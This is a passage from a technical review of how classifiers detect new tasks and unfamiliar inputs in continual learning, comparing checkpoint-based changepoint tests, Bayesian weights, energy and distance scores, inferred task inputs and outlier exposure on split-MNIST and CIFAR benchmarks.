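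A network that was unsure about the new digits and gave each output 50% would have a loss of only 0.69. An overconfident network has a higher loss when its answers are wrong, so overconfidence makes new digits easier to notice when labels are available, although it makes them hard to notice without labels. The loss stays low only if the network's old answers happen to match the new labels, in which case it already does the new task well.

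*TAME* (Zhu, Majzoubi and colleagues, 2022) builds on this observation by switching between several networks during training when a statistically significant deviation in the loss marks the start of a new task.

### Comparing the present with a saved copy

*Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints* (Titsias, Sygnowski and Chen, 2020) introduces a detector that works with an ordinary classifier. Its main component is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the network's weights.

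The saved copy is useful because it doesn't change. The current network keeps training, so when a new task begins it soon adapts and its loss falls again. The copy has not trained on any of the batches that arrive after it was saved, and its losses on them should vary around a constant level until the data change.

In the main experiments, the program saves a copy every 50 training steps and uses it 100 steps later. The copy scores the 100 labelled batches that have arrived since then, using the logarithm of the loss because this is closer to a bell curve than the loss itself. The program then considers every way to split the 100 scores into an earlier and a later part, with at least 25 scores in each, and calculates

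$$Z = \max_{\text{splits}} \left[\, 100 \ln S_{\text{all}} - n_1 \ln S_1 - n_2 \ln S_2 \,\right]$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of scores in the two parts, and $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_{\text{all}}$ are the variances of the earlier scores, the later scores and all 100 together. If nothing has changed, the three variances are similar and $Z$ is small. If the average jumps at some point, the whole set is more spread out than either part, and $Z$ is large.

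For example, suppose the scores have a variance of 1 on both sides of a jump in the middle of the window. A jump of size $j$ raises the overall variance to about $1 + j^2/4$, so $Z$ is about $100 \ln(1 + j^2/4)$. This makes $Z$ about 22 for a jump of one standard deviation and about 45 for a jump of one and a half. The threshold for the first test after a new task begins is 34.7, so the program would usually miss the smaller jump and detect the larger one.

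The threshold is high because the program runs many tests. Titsias and colleagues limited the total probability of a false alarm between two real changes to 0.01% and gave each successive test a slightly smaller share of that probability. They prove that this limit holds if the scores are independent and follow a bell curve.

### How well it worked

The experiments used labelled batches of 10 to 100 images. Each task lasted at least 500 batches and then ended at a random time. An alarm counted as correct if it placed the change within five batches of the true position.

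The score is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of correctly detected changes by the number of real changes plus false alarms. Split-MNIST has four changes, so a program that found three of them and raised one false alarm would score 3/5, or 0.60.

For comparison, a simpler one-step test used no saved copy and compared the losses on each batch with those on the previous batch using Welch's t-test.

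| Data | Saved copy, batches of 10 | One-step test, batches of 10 | Saved copy, batches of 100 | One-step test, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Permuted-MNIST | 0.77 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-100, five classes per task | 0.98 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| MNIST, one digit replaced at a time | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR, one of five classes replaced at a time | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

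On split-MNIST, the saved copy detected every change in all ten runs without false alarms, even with batches of 10. At that batch size, a Bayesian method for detecting changes in the same kind of score reached at most 0.71.

The perfect score slightly overstates how well the method works, because Titsias and colleagues chose the false-alarm limit and the window length in preliminary runs on split-MNIST. They kept the same settings for the other datasets, so those results are a fairer test. They gave the one-step test an advantage by reporting only its results at the best threshold for each dataset.

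The last row, the hardest case, uses 44 CIFAR classes in 40 tasks, and each task replaces one of the previous task's five classes. A batch of 10 therefore contains about two images of the new class, and the other eight dilute the effect of those two on the average loss. With batches of 10, 96% of the program's alarms were correct, so the low score of 0.24 means that it missed about three quarters of the changes.

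Larger batches helped because averaging 100 losses instead of 10 divides the spread by about three, so a jump of one standard deviation becomes about three. $Z$ rises from 22 to 125, but each test then needs 10,000 labelled images instead of 1,000.

On permuted-MNIST with batches of 10, the program found 97% of the changes, but only 79% of its alarms were correct, with about two false alarms per run. This false alarm rate is far above the 0.01% limit, so the assumptions behind the proof must have failed. The reason may be that average scores from smaller batches follow a bell curve less closely, as Titsias and colleagues show. With batches of 20, the program made no errors.

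The program also needs at least 25 batches after a change to detect it, and because it tests only every 50 steps, the delay can be almost 75 batches. With batches of 10, this is roughly 250 to 750 labelled images. During this delay, the network trains on the new task as if it were the old one, which can damage what it has learned. The saved copies help here too, because the program can go back to one from before the change.

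### Does the network detect the change?

These results contradict the claim that task changes are undetectable with a conventional network. The classifier in the split-MNIST experiment had two hidden layers of 100 units, one set of weights and an ordinary cross-entropy loss, and it used some stored images to prevent forgetting. Its losses were enough to detect every task change.

The program around the classifier raised the alarms. The classifier can't compare new images with earlier ones, because its output for one image doesn't depend on the images before it. The program therefore had to store about two old copies of the weights and the last 100 labelled batches, and then run a statistical test. This is a modest addition, since none of these parts required any training and a training program already calculates the loss at every step, but it doesn't work without labels.

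*Task-agnostic Continual Learning with Hybrid Probabilistic Models* (2021) uses image likelihoods instead of the classifier's softmax output to detect a new task. It trains a model of how likely each image is within its class, and raises an alarm when a batch's average likelihood is unusually high or low for the current task. The paper reports that this measure alone is enough for robust detection on split-MNIST.

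### When the change is gradual

Titsias and colleagues assume that the data change abruptly. In practice, new digits might slowly become more common among the old ones, or the images might drift as a scanner ages.

The test for a jump is weak against gradual changes. Suppose a change eventually moves the average score by three standard deviations. If it happens at once in the middle of the window, $Z$ is about 118, well above the threshold of about 35. If it is spread evenly over 1,000 batches, the average moves by only 0.3 standard deviations within any window of 100. That adds less than 1 to $Z$, so the program wouldn't detect the change.

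A longer window would help. If a copy saved before the drift began scored all 1,000 batches, the same formula would give a $Z$ of almost 400. But the program would take much longer to report a change, and a window this long could contain several changes if tasks were short. Titsias and colleagues suggest looking for changes at different time scales as future work.

Even then, the alarm would give a misleading time for the change. The formula always picks a single point as the boundary. In a steady drift, that point falls near the middle, although nothing special happened there.

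The position of a task boundary can affect later results. Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, using 40 weeks of internet traffic from a Czech university provider. They trained a network to forecast the traffic of 100 addresses, dividing the same data into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days and keeping the model and training budget fixed. The table shows the average forecasting error for four ways of training on the tasks in sequence.

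| Method | 9-day tasks | 30-day tasks | 44-day tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 |
| Replay of stored examples | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 |
| LwF | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 |

Elastic weight consolidation had the highest error with 9-day tasks and the lowest with 44-day tasks. Forgetting also depended on how the data was divided into tasks. For ordinary training, the average increase in error on earlier tasks was 0.08 with 9-day tasks and 5.71 with 44-day tasks, so forgetting could appear either negligible or serious on the same data.

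Some of the difference in error may come from the way Filat and colleagues scaled the data. They divided the values in each task by that task's largest training value, so changing the task boundaries also changed the scaling. This affects all four methods, though, so it is less likely to explain why the methods' ranking changed.

They also moved each boundary by up to a day and measured how much this changed the differences between tasks. The effect was about twice as large for 9-day tasks as for 44-day tasks, so a detector that is a day late would matter more when tasks are short.

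This experiment involved forecasting rather than classification, and the researchers set the boundaries by the calendar instead of using a detector. But it shows a difficulty that split-MNIST avoids, because the internet traffic has no agreed boundaries. A detector's Jaccard index would therefore depend on which division the researchers treated as correct. In split-MNIST, an alarm can be checked against the known point where the digits switch from 0 and 1 to 2 and 3.

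## What added components change

With a saved copy of the weights, a program can detect a new task once labels arrive, but not from a single unlabelled image. Researchers have tried to make detection from a single image possible by adding something to the network, its training or the way a program interprets its output. To measure the effect of an addition, we would compare it with a conventional network trained on the same data, keeping everything else the same. Few published comparisons are that well controlled, so I also note what else changed.

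### Many sets of weights instead of one

The cross-entropy loss constrains the output only on the training images, so many sets of weights fit the 0s and 1s equally well but behave differently on other images. A Bayesian network averages the predictions of several such sets, drawn from its distribution over weights.

Suppose one set of weights separates 0s from 1s by checking for ink in the centre of the image, and another by checking how wide the digit is. Both classify every training image correctly. An 8 is wide but also has ink in the centre, so the first set gives "1" a probability of 99% and the second gives "0" 99%. Each prediction is confident, but their average is 50% for each digit. The entropy of the average is 0.693, of which 0.637 comes from disagreement. For an ambiguous digit, both sets might give 50%, and none of the 0.693 would come from disagreement.

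Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, tested this on a sequence of four tasks. In each, the network had to name the family of the animal in a photograph, such as felines. Each task showed one new species from each of the same five families. After three tasks, the Bayesian network still had 93% accuracy on the first task and reached 74% on the fourth, which it had not yet been trained on. The conventional network had 72% and 65%.

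Bonnet and colleagues then showed both networks images of whales, which belong to none of the five families. The Bayesian network's disagreement separated the whales from the familiar animals, but the conventional network's softmax entropy did not. They show this with histograms and give no AUROC, so we can't say how large the difference was.

The comparison also changed three things at once by giving the Bayesian network a distribution over weights, its own learning rule that protected earlier tasks, and a different uncertainty score. The entropy of its averaged prediction would have been more comparable to the conventional network's score. Both networks also received their features from a larger network trained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include two kinds of whale. That larger network had already learned to distinguish whales from other animals, which makes this test easier than one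 with a new pair of digits.

### How the disagreement disappears

In another experiment, Bonnet and colleagues trained small networks on 200 different pixel shuffles of MNIST and tested whether the networks' uncertainty distinguished the last shuffle from pictures of clothing. FOO-VB Diagonal, a Bayesian method, did worst of all the methods, behind even plain training with no protection against forgetting.

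The reason they give is that its distribution over weights became too narrow. If the data stay the same, the variance of a weight after $t$ training steps is roughly

$$\sigma^2 \approx \frac{1}{tH}$$

where $H$ measures how sharply the loss rises when that weight changes. The variance shrinks towards zero, and eventually all the sampled networks are nearly identical. Their own method gradually discards old evidence, so that only about the last $N$ steps count. The variance then settles at

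$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{NH + 1/\sigma_0^2}$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance before training. In a test with 1,000 passes through MNIST, they used $N = 180{,}000$ and $\sigma_0 = 0.06$. If $H$ were 0.01, a weight's standard deviation would settle at about 0.022 with forgetting, but would fall to 0.0013 without it. In that test, their method kept an AUROC close to 100%, while FOO-VB Diagonal and the conventional networks lost most of their ability to recognise unfamiliar images.

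This answers part of the objection by Li and colleagues that uncertainty about the weights disappears with enough data, but it does so by treating the network as if it had seen less data than it has. The remaining uncertainty depends on a memory length that the designer picks, so it no longer reflects only what the data leave undetermined.

### Why exact inference doesn't guarantee detection

Practical Bayesian networks only approximate the correct distribution over weights, and this approximation could cause their failures. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) studies cases where the calculation is exact, so approximation cannot explain any failures there.

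In one thought experiment, a model allows only two possible functions, which differ everywhere. A few training examples rule one of them out, and the model then has no uncertainty about any input, familiar or not. Bayesian inference only removes functions that don't fit the data, so disagreement on unfamiliar inputs depends on the prior, which specifies how plausible each function is before training.

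For a neural network, the prior comes from the architecture and the initial distribution over weights. An infinitely wide network is equivalent to a Gaussian process, a model for which the exact answer has a formula when the network predicts a number instead of a class. The variance of the prediction for a new input $x$ is

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x, x) - \sum_i \beta_i(x)\, k(x, x_i)$$

The function $k$, fixed by the architecture, describes how strongly the outputs for two inputs vary together. The first term is the uncertainty before training, and the sum is how much the training examples $x_i$ reduce it, with weights $\beta_i$ that depend on the data.

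With an RBF kernel, $k(x, x') = e^{-\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 / 2l^2}$, the initial variance is 1 everywhere and only nearby training examples reduce it much, which is what we want from a detector. After one noise-free example, the variance is 0.63 at a distance of $l$ and above 0.999 at a distance of $3l$.

ReLU networks have a different kernel, which does not track the distance between images, and their initial uncertainty depends on how bright the image is. As a result, the variance can be zero even far from a training image. In a ReLU network without constant offsets, for example, doubling every pixel doubles the output. If training fixes the output for one image at exactly 1, every set of weights that fits it must give 2 for the doubled image and 100 for the same image made a hundred times as bright. The variance is therefore zero for every brighter or dimmer copy of that image.

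D'Angelo and Henning also ran exact inference on split-MNIST. They trained on 1,000 images from one pair of digits, with −1 and 1 as targets, and used the standard deviation of the prediction as the uncertainty score. The table shows averages over the five pairs.

| Prior | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.9% | 88.4% | 99.5% |
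| RBF kernel, $l = 1$ | 99.4% | 84.9% | 89.3% |
| RBF kernel, $l = 5$ | 99.5% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| RBF kernel, $l = 10$ | 99.4% | 88.4% | 99.0% |

Clothing almost always got a higher uncertainty than digits, with an AUROC of 99.5%. The most uncertain test digit did have a much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing, but comparing the extremes of two large groups makes the separation look worse than it is.

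The column for other digits is the more important evidence. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, an AUROC of 88.4% means flagging about half of the new digits, with one false alarm per 20 familiar ones. This experiment didn't include a conventional network, but the softmax outputs of the three methods that protected each task's weights had AUROCs between 85.8% and 94.5% on the same problem. The comparison is rough because those networks trained on more images. Still, exact inference clearly didn't make split-MNIST easy.

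The RBF kernel works well in low dimensions but did no better on digits. Some unfamiliar images are closer to the training images, pixel by pixel, than some test digits are. A short length $l$ makes the model uncertain about ordinary test digits, a long one makes it certain about some unfamiliar images, and no value in between avoids both problems.

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that good detection can conflict with good prediction. In their example, building the knowledge that a curve repeats itself into the prior halved the error on test data, from 0.029 to 0.014. It also made the model confident far beyond the training range, because the prior implies that the pattern continues. I think this is the strongest part of their case, because a designer who wants a network to generalise wants it to be confident about inputs it wasn't trained on.

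### Where Bayesian weights help most

*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It compares conventional and Bayesian networks of the same basic design, trained on small sets of images and both scored by entropy. Each Bayesian prediction used 500 sampled sets of weights. The AUROCs below are averages over four sets of unfamiliar images.

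| Training images | Accuracy, conventional | Accuracy, Bayesian | AUROC, conventional | AUROC, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MNIST | 84.2% | 92.6% | 46.8% | 85.8% |
| 1,000 MNIST | 88.3% | 95.2% | 73.3% | 91.8% |
| 5,000 MNIST | 97.0% | 97.9% | 79.4% | 95.6% |
| 5,000 CIFAR-10, pretrained | 86.1% | 88.0% | 90.5% | 91.2% |

With few images, the Bayesian network was also a much better classifier, so part of its advantage may come from less overfitting. Less overfitting can't explain the third row, where the accuracies differ by less than one point and the AUROCs by 16.

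However, the conventional MNIST networks were unusually poor detectors. Hendrycks and Gimpel's network, trained on the full dataset, had an AUROC of 96% on Omniglot characters. The conventional network had 72% when trained on 5,000 images. When trained on 500, it had 15%, so it was usually more confident about Omniglot than about digits. A better baseline leaves less room for improvement. On CIFAR-10, where both networks started from pretrained weights, the Bayesian network scored only 0.7 points higher than the conventional one. Henning and colleagues, who trained on the full dataset, also found little or no benefit for the larger networks on split-MNIST.

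In the CIFAR-10 experiment, disagreement among the sampled networks, which should be the purest measure of epistemic uncertainty, had an average AUROC of 68.7% on its own, compared with 90.5% for the conventional network's entropy. Raina and Schmah suspect that their prior was too simple. This supports D'Angelo and Henning's point that the prior determines how much the sampled networks disagree.

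### The energy score

A cheaper option is to keep the trained network and compute a different score from it. The energy score is

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and a detector treats inputs with high energy as unfamiliar. Unlike the softmax, it keeps the common level of the logits, since adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy by 5.

This helps even though cross-entropy does not constrain the logits' common level, because the starting weights and the penalty on large weights can determine that level. For one image, the gradient for class $k$'s output weights is $(p_k - y_k)h$. These gradients sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the classes' weight vectors. The sum starts small and random, and a penalty on large weights shrinks it further. The average logit therefore tends to stay near zero, so a large logit for one class has to come with negative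 logits for others.

Once the logits are centred on zero, the energy mostly measures how strongly the features respond, and it is less sensitive than softmax confidence to two classes having similarly high logits. For example, a messy digit might have logits of 8 for both "1" and "7" and −2 for the other eight classes, while an unrelated picture has a logit of 3.6 for "7" and −0.4 for the rest. Softmax confidence is 50% for the digit and 86% for the picture, so it wrongly ranks the picture as more familiar. The energies are −8.7 for the digit and −3.8 for the picture, and lower energy indicates a more familiar input, so the energy score ranks them correctly.

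This advantage disappears with two classes. If the logits are $g/2$ and $-g/2$, the energy is $-\ln(e^{g/2} + e^{-g/2})$, which depends only on the size of the gap $g$, just as confidence does. On a split-MNIST task, the energy score can rank images differently from confidence only through a common level in the two logits that remains from the random starting weights or the details of training. There is no reason for that level to be higher for familiar digits.

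The largest logit is closely related to the energy score. With ten classes, the negative energy exceeds the largest logit by at most 2.3. Raina and Schmah measured how well the largest logit and two distance-based scores detect unfamiliar images.

| Score, conventional network | 500 MNIST | 1,000 MNIST | 5,000 MNIST | 5,000 CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 46.8% | 73.3% | 79.4% | 90.5% |
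| Largest logit | 41.4% | 50.4% | 76.1% | 90.7% |
| Distance to training logits | 86.0% | 85.4% | 92.2% | 81.8% |
| Distance, adjusted for class | 84.9% | 87.0% | 94.0% | 90.3% |

The largest logit did worse than entropy on MNIST and about equally well on CIFAR-10. The optimiser may partly explain the MNIST results. Raina and Schmah used Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, so the sum of the weight vectors, and with it the average logit, can drift.

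In the Bayesian networks, by contrast, the largest logit worked very well when Raina and Schmah averaged the logits over the 500 sets of weights. Its mean AUROC was 93.5% with 1,000 digits and 92.6% on CIFAR-10, slightly better than entropy both times. If one set of weights gives two classes logits of 8 and 0 and another gives them 0 and 8, the averages are 4 and 4. Disagreement between sets of weights therefore lowers the largest average logit, and the score no longer depends only on the arbitrary level of one network's logits.

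### Density and distance

The feature density score, which gained 4.2 points of AUROC on average in the experiments of Pearce and colleagues, usually comes from fitting one multidimensional bell curve to the features of each class and adding them up:

$$q(h) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of training images in class $c$, and $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are the mean and spread of their features. A low $q(h)$ marks the image as unfamiliar.

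The distance scores in the table come from a simpler, related method. Raina and Schmah stored the logits of all the training images and measured the distance from a new image's logits to the fifth-nearest of them (the tenth-nearest for CIFAR-10). Their adjusted version also accounts for how much closer the image is to one class than to the others. In one of their examples, the network classified a picture of clothing as a 2. The picture's logit for "2" was typical, but its logits for "0" and "8" were unlike those of real 2s, so the full set of logits gave more information than the largest one alone.

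With 5,000 digits, the adjusted distance raised the conventional network's AUROC from 79.4% to 94.0%, compared with 95.6% for the Bayesian network's entropy. A single conventional network therefore achieved about nine tenths of the improvement without a distribution over weights. With 500 digits, the plain distance matched the Bayesian entropy. In both cases, the logits contained information that the softmax confidence did not capture.

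On CIFAR-10, though, the plain distance was almost nine points worse than entropy. Someone who doesn't know which unfamiliar images to expect can't tell which of these scores will be better.

### A task input that the network can adjust

*Gradient-based inference of abstract task representations for generalization in neural networks* (Hummos, del Río and colleagues, 2024) gives the network an extra input that describes the current task. The network infers this input when it isn't provided.

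Their simplest example is a stream of numbers that switches between an average of 0.2 and an average of 0.8 every 20 to 50 steps. During training, a network predicts the next number and receives two extra inputs that show which average currently applies. During testing, the weights stay fixed and the program has to work out the extra inputs itself. After each prediction, it calculates how changing these inputs would affect the error, then adjusts them to reduce it. When the stream switches, the old setting starts to produce errors, and the adjustments move the inputs towards the other setting. The method can detect the switch because each new number shows whether the last prediction was right, as labels do for a classifier.

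For images, they used a network that compresses a digit into a short code and reconstructs the digit from that code. The reconstructing half also receives ten inputs that indicate which digit it is. To classify an unlabelled image, the program sets all ten to the same value, measures the reconstruction error $R$, and takes one step:

$$\hat{q} = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(\bar{q} - \nabla_q R(\bar{q})\bigr)$$

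where $\bar{q}$ is the even starting point. If raising the input for "7" would reduce the error a lot, "7" gets a high value in $\hat{q}$. For a shoe, no digit label should help much with the reconstruction, and all ten values should stay low.

Hummos and colleagues trained this network and a convolutional classifier on MNIST and tested them on pictures of clothing. They first equalised the brightness of the two datasets so that a detector could not separate them by brightness alone. The AUROC was 89% for the network's inferred input and 73% for the classifier's softmax confidence. The network was less accurate on digits than the classifier, at 85.5% against 91.4%.

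The 16-point gain comes from more than the extra input, since the new network also had a different structure, loss and score. The reconstruction loss may matter most, because a network must keep information about the bar at the top of a 7 to redraw it, whereas a classifier can discard anything that doesn't help separate its classes. The classifier was also weak by MNIST standards. On the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, the one-step method classified only 18.5% of images correctly, so its usefulness beyond simple images is doubtful.

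### Training on outside examples

The additions described so far leave a gap in the training loss, which puts no value on being unsure about outsiders. Outlier exposure fills it by adding images from outside the task and training the network to give every class the same probability on them. The gradient for such an image is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \frac{1}{K}$$

When a two-class network is 99% confident about an outside image, training it towards equal probabilities gives a gradient of magnitude 0.49 on each logit, compared with 0.01 for a familiar digit that it classifies correctly with the same confidence. A few outside images can therefore change the network's behaviour quickly. Hein and colleagues' noise penalty works in a similar way but did little for images that resemble the training data. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, training with real photographs raised near-OOD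 AUROC on CIFAR-10 by almost seven points.

When tasks arrive in sequence, the designer can't collect images of future tasks, so Kim, Esmaeilpour and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Based on OOD Detection and Task Masking*, used images from the current task to make out-of-distribution examples. Their system, CLOM, combines HAT and CSI, which raised accuracy on split-MNIST from 81.9% to 94.4% without task labels.

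CLOM turns every training image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treats each rotation of each class as a class of its own, so a task with two digits has eight outputs. It first trains the hidden layers to give images of the same class similar features and images of different classes dissimilar ones, and then trains the output layer. At test time, it turns the new image in the same four ways and averages the matching logits:

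$$f_j(x) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{r} f_{j,r}(x_r)$$

where $x_r$ is the image turned by angle $r$ and $f_{j,r}$ is the logit for class $j$ at that angle. A real member of the class should match at all four angles. An outsider might resemble the class at one angle, but is less likely to do so at every angle.

Adding rotations to CLOM, with the rest of the system unchanged, raised its accuracy on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes from 97.6% to 98.7% when the task was given and from 74.0% to 88.0% when it wasn't. The rotations helped much more when the network had to recognise which task an image belonged to. The other training changes account for most of the remaining improvement over HAT, which scored 62.7% when the task wasn't given.

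I would be careful about treating the split-MNIST gain as typical, because digits are an odd case for this method. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so the classifier for 6 and 7 in effect trains on examples from the 8/9 task. An upside-down 0 is still a 0, so the method trains the network to tell apart images that are practically the same.

CLOM can make the outputs of different tasks comparable by fitting one multiplier and one constant per task to a few saved images. With CIFAR-100 divided into 20 tasks, accuracy rose from 54.6% with no saved images to 57.7% with five per class, and only to 58.0% with 20 per class.

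*Class Incremental Learning with Task-Specific Batch Normalization and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that stores images from earlier tasks and gives each task's classifier an extra output for "unknown". The extra output removes the closed-set assumption. While a classifier learns its own classes, it also learns to label the stored images from other tasks as unknown. For a new image, the program picks the task whose classifier gives "unknown" the lowest probability.

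The first classifier has no earlier images to learn from, while the last one has stored images from every other task, so their "unknown" outputs aren't comparable at first. After each task, Zhou and colleagues therefore retrain all the output layers on the stored images, with each classifier treating every other task's images as unknown. The shared main network is pretrained and fixed. It has 11 million weights, and each task adds only about 15,000 more to rescale its features.

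With CIFAR-100 in ten tasks and 20 stored images per class, the method reached 69.6% accuracy at the end of the sequence. iCaRL, an older method that also stores images, reached 57.8% from the same pretrained network. The two systems differ in several ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the "unknown" output contributed. That output also learns only from other tasks in the sequence. It can be used to reject a shoe, which the lowest-entropy rule can't do, but training on digits doesn't specifically train it to.

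### Cost and gain

The changes in this table are relative to the plainest version in each comparison.

| Addition | Measured by | Extra work | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution over weights | Raina and Schmah | 500 sets of weights per prediction | AUROC +18.5 points with 1,000 digits, +0.7 on CIFAR-10 |
| Distance to training logits | Raina and Schmah | Storing the training logits | AUROC +12.1 points with 1,000 digits, −8.7 on CIFAR-10 |
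| Inferred task input | Hummos and colleagues | A reconstructing network and one gradient per image | AUROC +16 points, accuracy −6 |
| Rotated copies | Kim and colleagues | Longer training, four passes per task for each image | Accuracy without task labels +14 points |

None of these four needs outside data. Henning and colleagues' retraining on stored images did need such data, but it gained 19 points on split-MNIST, far more than the distribution over weights did alone.

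Repeated predictions are slow mainly because they take many passes. Raina and Schmah report 0.03 to 0.12 seconds for their Bayesian scores and 0.002 to 0.03 seconds for the others. In *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026) try to get useful disagreement from fewer passes. They train one network whose units switch at random between two activation functions, such as a ReLU and an alternative. Five passes give five different predictions, and their variance is the uncertainty score.

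The standard alternative, an ensemble, requires five separately trained networks. Another alternative, Monte Carlo dropout, also makes five passes through one network but switches units off at random, which discards part of the features each time. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues report that random switching gives competitive uncertainty estimates without training several models. They don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, so a high variance could still come from either a messy digit or a shoe.
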